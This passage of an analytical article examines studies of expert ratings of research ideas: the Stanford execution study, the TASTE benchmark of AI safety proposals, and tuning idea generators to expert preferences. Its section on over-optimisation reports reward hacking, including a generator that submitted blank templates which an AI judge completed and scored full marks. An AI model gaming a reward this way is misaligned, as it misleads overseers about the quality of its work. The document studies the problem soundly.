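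The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

### Three months of work on each idea

Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers for the execution study. Each researcher listed the topics they knew, and the organisers randomly assigned them a human or an AI idea on one of those topics without saying where it came from. Random assignment prevented researchers from choosing the ideas they liked best. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas.

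The researchers had three months, and spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing them in a four-page paper. They could change experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the method itself. The organisers stopped one project because the proposal was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method. Fifty-eight reviewers then read the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas, and wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project.

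The table gives the average scores out of 10, counting each idea once.

| Measure | Human: before | Human: after | Change | AI: before | AI: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

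The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution, but lower on all four afterwards. The human ideas' scores stayed about the same except on the overall measure, where they fell. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on every measure. Si and colleagues call the drop in scores after execution the ideation–execution gap.

The effectiveness row is the most informative, because the first score was a forecast and the second described an experiment's results. Reviewers had expected the AI methods to improve noticeably on existing ones, which is a 6 on the later form. After the experiments, the AI methods scored between 3 (roughly no improvement) and 5 (mixed results). The human methods scored slightly higher, at a little under 5, which is what reviewers had predicted for them.

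Both groups averaged an overall score of 4 or less, below the minimum of 6 for acceptance at a major conference.

### Did the human ideas turn out better?

Human ideas may have scored higher than AI ideas once both were carried out, but the study can't establish that they did. Their lead on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score was significant only when the analysis treated each review, rather than each idea, as a separate data point. The test based on reviews was also one-sided, meaning it checked only whether AI ideas were worse, while the test based on ideas was two-sided. A one-sided test halves the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction.

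For the overall score, the reported p-value implies a 95% range from roughly zero to 1.2 points in favour of the human ideas, so the human ideas may have had a substantial advantage or none. Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and they say their sample was too small to confirm it. If the observed gap in the overall score is real, I estimate that a study would need around 50 ideas from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

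The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores is statistically much stronger. It shows that the experts' early preference for these AI ideas disappeared, but not which ideas were better in the end. Si and colleagues argue that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the differences in quality between ideas. That works only if earlier scores predict later ones, and here they hardly did. The test is strong mainly because it adds the AI ideas' early lead to their final deficit. On the overall score, they began 0.79 points ahead and finished 0.56 behind, a total difference of 1.35 points. On novelty, their early lead made up 0.87 of the 1.04-point difference.

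### Did the early scores predict anything?

These are the correlations between an idea's score before execution and its score afterwards.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| 19 human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

None of the eight correlations is distinguishable from zero, which would take a correlation of about 0.40 in either direction with 24 ideas and about 0.46 with 19. The results therefore don't show that the early scores were worthless or, despite the −0.32, that the AI ideas that sounded more exciting proved less exciting.

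Noise in the scores also limited how high these correlations could be. Each early score was the average of two or three reviews, and the low reliability of single reviews in the 2024 data implies a reliability of only about 0.17 to 0.29 for such an average. If the later scores, with four or five reviews each, had a reliability of 0.6, the expected correlation would have been between 0.3 and 0.4 even if the reviewers' shared opinion had forecast the outcome perfectly. A study of this size could easily miss such a correlation, so the results are compatible with early scores that were useless or moderately useful.

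Random errors by individual reviewers can't easily explain why the AI ideas' scores fell as a group, because such errors mostly cancel in an average over 24 ideas. A drop of nearly two points suggests that the first reviewers had something in common, either a mistake about AI ideas or a standard that the second reviewers didn't share.

### Why the AI ideas lost more

The researchers who carried out the ideas do not seem to have spoiled them. They made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea, and Si and colleagues checked that these changes concerned experimental details. Reviewers gave the two groups almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original plan (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and for code quality.

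The changes made to the AI and human projects differed more in kind than in number. Researchers changed the evaluation metrics 13 times in the 24 AI projects and five times in the 19 human ones. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that, according to the researcher who tried to use it, doesn't exist. Another included two datasets that lacked the information its experiment needed. Reviewers in 2024 had complained of misused datasets and missing comparisons in the AI ideas, so some of these faults were visible in the written proposals, but they didn't lower the ideas' ratings much.

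Six of the AI ideas, and none of the human ones, included an evaluation by people that proved too expensive. One of them, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", proposed recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to rate an LLM's answers. A 2024 reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea had an LLM rate the answers instead, and a later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

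Without the six ideas, the scores of the remaining 18 fell by 1.11 on novelty, 1.84 on excitement, 1.92 on effectiveness and 2.01 overall, slightly more than those of the full 24. Si and colleagues conclude that the dropped evaluations account for a small part of the gap, but these figures suggest they account for none of it. The dropped evaluations still count against the proposals, because every writer, human or AI, had the same three-month limit, and the AI system earned credit for studies that nobody could run in that time.

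The better explanation is that the first reviewers assumed the methods would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", but added that the method might well be ineffective, in which case there might be no paper. After execution, reviewers could see the results. One noted that the AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was not markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, and gave it a low overall score.

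Reviewers who assume that ideas will succeed should overrate all of them, so this assumption alone doesn't explain why scores fell for AI ideas and mostly didn't for human ones. The written comments from 2024 may explain the difference. Reviewers described the human ideas as closer to existing research and more practical, and one said of a human idea, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work". A reviewer who takes success for granted gives an idea no credit for being likely to succeed, which makes bold ideas look better than safe ones. The 0.10 correlation between feasibility and the overall score suggests that reviewers scored roughly this way.

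Reviewers also had more to criticise once the experiments were finished. They mentioned weak baselines (the existing methods a new one has to beat), missing analyses, high computing costs and doubtful metrics, most of which they had rarely raised about the plans. This probably explains the human ideas' 0.63-point drop on the overall score, since their other scores hardly changed. If the tougher standard lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount, 1.35 points of the AI ideas' drop are still unexplained.

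*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the reasoning behind published research projects, offers a similar interpretation of the two studies, attributing the gap partly to the ideas and partly to the judges. The data don't allow a cleaner separation of the two, because when an idea sounds better than it is, the idea has a fault and the reader has missed it.

### Luck, style and effort

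Part of the fall in scores is probably regression to the mean. When a group is chosen for its unusually high scores, luck has usually raised some of them, so the average falls when the group is scored again. These ideas weren't chosen by score, but the 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out happened to have started about half a point above the average of all 49 AI ideas on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. The 19 human ideas they carried out had started slightly below the average of all the human ideas on the same measures.

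One can correct for this by starting from the averages of all the ideas in the 2024 study instead of the averages of the 43 ideas.

| Measure | AI lead among the 43 ideas | AI lead among all 98 ideas | Extra AI fall, as reported | Extra AI fall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 1.25 | 0.62 | 1.84 | 1.21 |
| Effectiveness | 1.17 | 0.38 | 1.83 | 1.04 |
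| Overall | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.35 | 0.70 |

Correcting for regression to the mean removes a tenth of the difference on novelty and nearly half of it on the overall score. By a rough calculation, the extra fall would still be significant for novelty and excitement, but would narrowly miss significance for effectiveness and the overall score. This correction is slightly too large, because it treats the high initial scores as entirely luck when some of those ideas may really have been better than average. It should also be smaller if some of the 24 ideas came from the set Si picked by hand, which had scored higher. Regression to the mean therefore accounts for only part of the result.

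Execution also changed who wrote the text. In 2024 the reviewers read proposals drafted by an AI system or a human, while in 2025 they read papers written by human researchers for both groups. If some of the AI proposals' lead came from their length or persuasive presentation, that advantage would have disappeared even if every experiment had gone perfectly. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point, although whether a method is new doesn't depend on whether it works.

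The novelty scores may also have fallen for other reasons. The second reviewers spent about 52 minutes on each review, compared with 32 in the first round, and may have found more of the earlier work. They could also count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, so some ideas may have seemed less novel by then. To separate these explanations, experts would have to rate the 43 plans again after the human researchers had rewritten them but before anyone saw results. Whichever explanation is right, the early lead didn't reflect a lasting difference in worth.

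The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours versus 113 for human ideas. Those given AI ideas knew at least as much about their topics as those given human ideas, so lack of expertise is an unlikely cause. The AI ideas may have taken less work, or the researchers may have decided sooner that they weren't promising. Researchers could publish the finished project as their own, which gave them a reason to work harder on a promising idea. In that case, some of the drop came from lower effort, though the lower effort was itself a response to the ideas. With so few people in each group, the difference could also be chance.

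The dropouts are a smaller worry. Twenty-three of the 66 recruits didn't finish, and apart from the case of the vague proposal, they gave personal reasons. If people were more likely to quit for such reasons when their idea was going badly, the finished projects would be better on average than the full set of ideas, and the bias would favour whichever source produced more hopeless ideas.

The final scores were still expert opinion. The reviewers knew more than the first group because they had seen results, but they could share a preference for positive findings or familiar kinds of experiment. A careful test of an interesting idea can be good science even if the idea fails, but it would have scored badly on effectiveness here. No one has checked whether the higher-scoring projects led to better research later. The study therefore shows that expert ratings change when experts see results,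 but it doesn't show that the early ratings were wrong about the science.

### Newer models and other fields

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and the ideas all came from one area of AI research where projects are cheap. Si and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to research that needs complex models or large-scale data collection. In a laboratory science, the gap could be wider, because plans can fail in more ways, or narrower, because reviewers there may be more used to asking whether a plan is practical.

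No direct replication with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the nearest successor, *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven new language-processing papers and asked for small follow-up experiments. Each model proposed five experiments at a time, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the five. AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three LLMs judged the outcomes.

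The LLM judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. So current models propose a good deal of worthwhile work, but they were less good at ranking it. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of its five more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. This resembles the weak link between early and late scores in the Stanford data, although here the early judges were the models themselves. The study included no human ideas or human reviewers, so it can't show whether experts still overrate AI ideas.

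A much larger project let 936 AI agents, run by 35 laboratories, carry out and write up their own studies over twelve weeks. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) reports that the agents checked results reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the same contrast. This is the reverse of what reviewers said in 2024 about AI ideas that had not been carried out, but it fits the later finding that those ideas' lead in novelty didn't last. However, the agents both chose the ideas and did the work, so a dull study could have begun as a good idea.

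In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) tried to separate the quality of ideas from the quality of execution, and found that AI-generated research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and by 0.90 on execution. If that holds in other fields, better execution alone wouldn't make up for the weaker ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) didn't have the ideas carried out, but checked how many of the next year's leading research keywords they had anticipated. AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords, and human papers that followed up the same work covered 36.5%. The human papers had an advantage because they were part of the literature that was moving towards those keywords, and the measure also reflects a topic's popularity, which doesn't necessarily make it good.

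Developers of new systems still mostly have ideas rated without carrying them out, as in the first half of the Stanford experiment. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), two annotators compared proposals on 50 research problems without knowing which system had written them, and nobody carried the proposals out. The paper treats coming up with ideas as a skill to train and test separately from implementation. This has some merit, because a brilliant idea can fail if it is carried out badly. Random assignment spreads less skilled researchers across the human and AI ideas, but it takes many projects to do so. The 43 projects in the Stanford study took about 4,400 hours of skilled work, and the hundred or so needed to settle whether the human ideas were really better would take more than 10,000. The amount of work required is one reason for the interest in automated execution, which *Towards Execution-Grounded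 Automated AI Research* (2026) explores.

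## Can experts be brought to agree about AI research proposals?

Most evaluations will probably keep relying on expert opinion, which is more useful if the experts agree. Baig and colleagues tried to get experts to agree more while building TASTE, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. This field studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet, so there is often no result to check a judgment against. A model therefore scores a point when it prefers the same proposal as an experienced researcher, whose verdict is the gold label (the human answer that a benchmark treats as correct).

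An expert's label is weak evidence if another expert would reverse it. When the researchers first scored the proposals, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. After discussion and several rounds of filtering, estimated agreement on the final benchmark was 77%.

### How the researchers scored the proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 empirical safety proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. The model inferred most of the questions from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and Baig and colleagues added some of their own. For each question, the system drafted 80 proposals and kept three, partly based on how closely they resembled the human-written ones. The researchers never saw the rejected drafts, which may have narrowed the range of quality they judged and so lowered their agreement.

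Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. A score of 1 meant a typical LLM idea, 3 meant something a research fellow might suggest, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher.

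The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores without having to reach a consensus. The two pairs didn't discuss the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This is a better test than agreement within a pair, because the members of a grant panel can agree with each other and still disagree with another panel.

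The researchers had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. The proposals were short, at about 280 words each, but the reviewers in the Stanford study spent 32 minutes on each of theirs.

### What discussion changed

The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched an outsider's.

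| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for strongly confident verdicts, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons, and fell for the rest.

Among comparisons made with strong confidence, about 45 of 76 were agreements before discussion and about 44 of 65 were afterwards. The number of agreements barely changed, but the group had about ten fewer disagreements. Some researchers may have changed their minds. Others may have become less sure after hearing a partner object, which would move their verdicts into the medium or weak group and lower agreement there. In that case, discussion mainly sorted the verdicts by confidence, which still helps an organiser who needs to know which ones to trust.

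Baig and colleagues also tested whether discussion raises agreement with outsiders more than averaging two researchers' scores would. They took the verdicts that were strongly confident before discussion and averaged each researcher's early scores with their partner's. Agreement with outsiders was 57% after averaging and 68% after discussion, and they conclude that discussion adds information. But the averaged verdicts kept their original confidence ratings, so discussion may have improved the scores themselves or only researchers' sense of which verdicts deserved strong confidence. The comparison also uses only 44 averaged verdicts and 58 discussed ones, so chance could produce a gap of this size.

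All seven researchers who gave strongly confident verdicts after discussion agreed with outsiders more often on those verdicts than on their initial ones, but the size of the improvement varied. One researcher, who accounted for 30 of the 58 comparisons, improved only from 59% to 62%. The other six had 28 comparisons between them and averaged about 75% agreement after discussion. The overall rise from 53% to 68% is probably not due to chance alone, but the nine-point difference between strongly confident verdicts before and after discussion may be.

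### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, summarise them and assign a main cause to each of 129 disagreements. The shares are therefore approximate. The last column is a judgment about what discussion could achieve in each case.

| Main cause | Share | Can discussion settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Seldom, without an experiment |
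| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Only if someone changes priorities |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Yes, if the partner knows it |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Partly |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% | Partly |
| Other causes | 19% | – |

Discussion can fix misreadings and gaps in knowledge, which together caused about a quarter of the disagreements. Disagreements caused by confusing text are harder to resolve. One pair of readers may settle on one interpretation and the other pair on another, which would raise agreement within each pair but not between the pairs.

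The two largest causes of disagreement, 44% of the total, would remain even if everyone had read carefully and knew the literature. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as the simplest and most basic first step, while their partner disliked its lack of novelty. They understood each other, agreed to disagree and left their rankings essentially unchanged. Lee, writing about peer review, considers this kind of disagreement legitimate.

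Baig and colleagues recommend organising future studies around researchers' narrower areas of expertise to reduce differences in their empirical expectations. That should help where researchers don't know the earlier work, but it may not bring their expectations closer, since specialist reviewers for the Norwegian funders disagreed more than general panel members did. Organisers could also tell everyone how much weight to give novelty. The scores would then agree more, but partly because the researchers were following the same instruction.

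### From 68% to 77%

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues paired up proposals that the same researcher had scored. They included proposals written for different questions, since the researchers used one scale throughout, and this produced many more pairs. They then applied three filters:

1. The researcher had strong confidence in the scores for both proposals after discussion.
2. The two scores differed by at least two points.
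3. No proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

The second filter removed close calls, which raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. Nearly three-quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3, so a two-point gap was possible only when at least one proposal was scored unusually high or low.

The 45 questions with three proposals each give 135 pairs of proposals on the same question, and at most 19 of these pairs passed the first two filters. Someone using the method to choose between rival answers to one question would therefore get a usable verdict on at most about one pair in seven. Those would mostly be the easy cases, which grant reviewers already handle fairly well.

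The third filter limits how often a proposal can appear. The first two filters left 166 pairs, and one proposal was in 40 of them. Capping the appearances of that proposal and three others reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Of these 92 pairs, 74 combine proposals for different questions, so often no outsider had scored both. To estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues picked at random one of the two scores outsiders had given each proposal, then checked whether the proposal with the higher score was the one the gold label ranked higher. Suppose the gold label ranks P above Q, the outsiders who read P gave it a 4 and a 2, and those who read Q gave it a 3 and a 2. Of the four possible combinations, two favour P, one favours Q and one is a tie. Ties don't count, so agreement on this pair is two-thirds. Across the 85 pairs that didn't end in ties, agreement was 77%.

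Baig and colleagues think this figure is slightly too low because two people may use the scale differently. When they counted only outsiders who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this measure covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The cap required choosing which pairs to drop, and choosing at random produced estimates between 70% and 82%. The four proposals that had appeared most often are still in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, agreement is about 70%, which implies roughly 87% on those 40. If everyone can see that one proposal is poor, agreement on ten pairs containing it is mostly the same judgment counted ten times. A fresh set of proposals would also contain some obvious cases, so agreement there might be between 70% and 77%.

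None of the filters uses the outsiders' scores, so the procedure isn't circular. But Baig and colleagues justify the filters by their effect on agreement in the same data that produced the 77%, which favours any filter that happened to work well there. They also collected ratings for 24 more questions and kept them out of the benchmark. Only four of the researchers took part, and the system started from published papers instead of fellowship proposals. Baig and colleagues considered these ratings lower quality because agreement was much lower. That may be right, but the low agreement could also mean that the method works less well on other material.

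Each gold label is still one person's judgment. Of the ten researchers, three supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including one who supplied 38, and four supplied none. Most of the comparisons with outsiders' scores supported the label on 63 pairs and went against it on 16. On the other 13, the outsiders were evenly split or tied. A model that sided with the majority of outsiders would lose a point on each of the 16 pairs where they went against the label.

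### How well AI models matched the labels

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels, followed by Kimi K3 (59%) and Grok 4.5 (58%). Most were close to 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was lowest at 41%.

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would still have reached 60% about half the time. Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But those tests used the same pairs, so a chance match with these labels could affect all of them.

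The ranking of the models also depends on details of the test. For the main results, each model predicted a particular anonymised researcher's scores. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, slightly above Fable 5. Haiku 4.5, the oldest model tested, matched 56% of the labels overall but only 40% without the pairs that included the four recurring proposals.

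Newer models were not consistently better. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 came out in June and July 2026, but Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all released in July, scored between 48% and 51%. A model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60% on this benchmark, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean a model's preferences are the opposite of the researchers'.

Some of the models' mistakes have a clear source. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge a proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question, but the models often judged by the question anyway. On the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question, Fable 5 matched 31% of the labels when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the probabilities many models gave, by as much as 25 percentage points.

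The gap between 60% and 77% shows that the models are poor at predicting which proposals these researchers strongly prefer, but not necessarily that they have worse research taste than people. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. The benchmark also includes only pairs about which a researcher felt sure, and on the unfiltered pairs the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) instead scored models by the results of experiments they designed for a fixed problem, and the best model outperformed the human experts.

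Even a model with perfect judgment would score below 100% on TASTE. If the researchers' errors were independent and equally common, 77% agreement between them would mean that each verdict was right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels. If the researchers shared a bias, a perfect judge could score even lower.

### AI proposals against human ones

All the proposals in TASTE are AI-written, but Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare their system's proposals with paraphrased human ones. The AI proposals won about half the time. But the raters agreed with one another only about half the time, as they would if they were guessing, so the result doesn't show that the system matches full-time safety researchers.

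The same exercise also compared the system's proposals with ones that Opus 4.6 had written without the drafting and filtering stages, and this too ended in a tie at about 50%. Either those stages added nothing or the raters couldn't see what they added. The raters had no discussion stage and couldn't report their confidence, and Baig and colleagues attribute both ties mostly to noise. They also suspect that forcing the texts into a similar style limited the ideas in a way that favoured the AI, although leaving out the affected pairs made no difference.

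In the other side study, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the Fellows Program in December 2025, against proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (a nonprofit) and the UK's AI Security Institute. The team had chosen the best two of 40 proposals written by an earlier LLM system, reformatted them and made small edits to the style. The selectors weren't told that an LLM had written them, and nobody noticed. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other came last.

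Baig and colleagues take this, along with other feedback and the best scores in their data, as a sign that an LLM system and careful human selection can produce proposals that look comparable to human ones in a review of up to 30 minutes. They attribute this partly to the limits of such short reviews. The first proposal fits their conclusion because it finished in the middle of a strong field, but the second doesn't. Two entries can't show how AI proposals do on average, especially since the team chose these two from 40. The trial is also a small example of experts disagreeing, since the selectors put one of the team's top two picks at the bottom.

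### Did agreement bring accuracy?

Some of the added agreement probably reflects more accurate verdicts. A researcher who discovers that they misread a proposal, or that someone has already done the work, can judge it better. The filters, by contrast, leave every score unchanged and discard the pairs on which experts are likely to differ.

Agreement can also rise because judges know what their colleagues like. The researchers were told to give preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", which partly meant predicting the consensus. All ten came through two organisations, and their instructions used a well-known Anthropic paper as the example of a top-scoring idea. This shared background can't have had a very strong effect, since the researchers still barely agreed in the first round of scoring. But it may matter more for the confident verdicts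 in the benchmark, where a researcher could be sure of a proposal because it so clearly follows or departs from the community's usual approach.

The gold labels tended to favor proposals that AI models considered more novel and less tractable. Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals in each pair, and the researchers' preferences correlated with the models' judgments of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) and tractability (−0.29 to −0.42). The instructions encouraged some of this by telling researchers not to worry if a project was slightly too large, because someone could adjust its scope later.

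Reviewers in the Stanford study also favoured novelty over feasibility, and their enthusiasm for the AI ideas mostly faded once the ideas were carried out. The safety researchers may have had better reasons for the same preference, since a hard project can be worth more than an easy one. Nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals, so it is unknown whether the ones the researchers chose would have produced better research.

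## What happens when AI systems are tuned to expert preferences?

Benchmarks such as TASTE use expert verdicts to measure AI systems, but developers also use these verdicts to build them. In the simplest method, a system writes many ideas, and a scoring model fitted to experts' ratings picks the one it scores highest. Developers can also train the system with a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. The reward model scores each idea, and training makes the system more likely to produce ideas like those that scored high. Either method favors whatever the experts reward, including features that have nothing to do with scientific worth.

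### How a useful score goes wrong

Suppose 100 ideas vary in quality and, just as much, in some unrelated feature that every expert likes, such as fashionable vocabulary. A scoring model that perfectly reproduces the experts' ratings picks the top idea. On average, that idea scores about 3.5 points above the mean, where a point is one standard deviation of quality, but only about 1.8 of those points come from quality. Selection still helps, but experts who compare the chosen idea with a human-written one of average quality and vocabulary will see a lead twice as large as the real one. An expert preference is therefore weaker evidence of quality when the system was tuned to please experts.

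The damage is greater when some outputs have an extreme amount of the irrelevant feature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers to a prompt, where quality makes up 60% of the score and irrelevant appeal makes up 40%.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | Quality | Irrelevant appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
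| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score correlates with quality at 0.88 across the answers the system normally gives, so it would look excellent in a validation study. But a system trained to maximise the score will always give C, the worst answer. C is so rare before training that the study would probably not reveal this.

Errors in expert ratings mislead a system tuned to those ratings when the errors favour some outputs over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. Experts who overrate all ideas equally would therefore not mislead the system.

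Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the training score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which one model stood in for human judges and a second, imperfect model supplied the training reward. As training went on, the first model's scores rose and then declined. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in models trained to satisfy checklists. In the medical runs, a separate test score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to roughly 28% as the training score climbed to 72%. In the science runs, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak. Neither experiment used scientists' ratings of research ideas, so they show how over-optimisation works but not how quickly it would set in if models were trained on those ratings.

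### Idea generators trained for approval

*Debate as Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case in a system that writes scientific ideas. An AI judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper and rewarded a match. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training data, then rose almost to the maximum. The generator had stopped writing ideas and was submitting a template with placeholders in place of the reasoning and the answer. The judge had the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself and gave full marks. The developers noticed only when they read the high-scoring samples.

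A human expert would notice a blank template but might miss an old idea in new words. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to guard against this in *TIGER*, where they trained a small model to write ideas that suit a particular researcher. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas, and the team trained a separate reward model for each researcher. While the small model was being trained, another LLM rewrote every idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it. A separate judge deducted points for faults such as repackaged work and invented gaps in the literature.

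The two researchers then each compared 30 pairs of ideas and preferred their own system's to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 and 17 pairs respectively. Chance alone would produce a combined result at least this good about 8% of the time. Even a clear win would show only that the system had learnt what each researcher likes, which is the paper's stated aim.

The two reward models mostly learnt preferences that both researchers shared. The first researcher's model predicted that researcher's preferences in 77% of pairs, and the second researcher's model predicted them in 75% of the same pairs. Reward models trained on the ratings of three LLMs predicted the two researchers' preferences in only 46% to 67% of pairs. Training on LLM ratings would therefore have tuned the system to different preferences.

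### Ratings that change between readings

A system tuned to one round of ratings also learns whatever was peculiar to that round. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, the researchers each rated six AI-written ideas and one human-written control idea, taken from another researcher's published paper in their field. The control idea was the same in both waves, but the researchers didn't know it would return. Each idea received nine scores, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

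The test-retest reliability of the control idea's overall score was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.76. The typical error in a single score was 1.585 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A change between two scores contains two such errors, so the smallest change that stands out from noise is

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 = 4.4 points

A researcher may give the same idea a 5 in March and a 9 in April without having changed their mind. Ratings of originality were about as stable as overall scores, but ratings of clarity were much less stable.

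The reliability of 0.59 is higher than the 0.2 to 0.4 usual for two different reviewers of the same proposal or paper. This suggests that some of the disagreement between experts reflects opinions they would repeat on a second reading. The comparison is rough because each researcher rated a control idea from their own field, so anyone who was generous both times raised the reliability, and some may have remembered their first score.

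Zhang and colleagues also tested whether tuning improved the AI ideas. An AI evaluator chose the first six ideas from a pool of 100, using weights the team set by hand. The team then fitted the evaluator to first-wave ratings from 41 faculty members and had it choose again from the same pool. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the unchanged control idea's score rose by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each researcher's change on the control idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points. The team concludes that the improvement was transient because the researchers' standards had changed.

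The evidence that standards changed is weak. The control idea's average rise of 0.44 points was not significant (p = 0.12), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. A separate group of 24 people rated the same seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by 0.13, which was also not significant.

Nearly half of the AI ideas in each selection appeared in both waves, and their scores give further reason to doubt that standards became more lenient. Among the ideas that appeared in only one wave, those in the second selection scored 0.57 points higher than those in the first. The gain across all AI ideas was only 0.29 points, so a rough calculation suggests that scores for the repeated ideas hardly changed. If standards had become more lenient in general, those scores should have risen too.

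The tuned evaluator may therefore have found ideas that experts liked somewhat more, while the control idea's rating rose by chance. The corrected gain for the ideas that appeared only once was 0.12 points (p = 0.70), and the confidence interval for all AI ideas runs from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45. The study is good evidence that individual ratings are unstable, but it doesn't show whether standards drifted or whether tuning helped.

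### When a model beats the agreement between reviewers

Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on the survey in which scientists rated AI-written hypotheses about their own research. The model learned to pick which of two hypotheses the same scientist had scored higher. On scientists it had not seen in training, the biology version was right in 69% of pairs for novelty, 67% for probability of being true and 62% for feasibility. The best existing reward models scored close to 50%. Bao and colleagues say their model exceeds the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61%.

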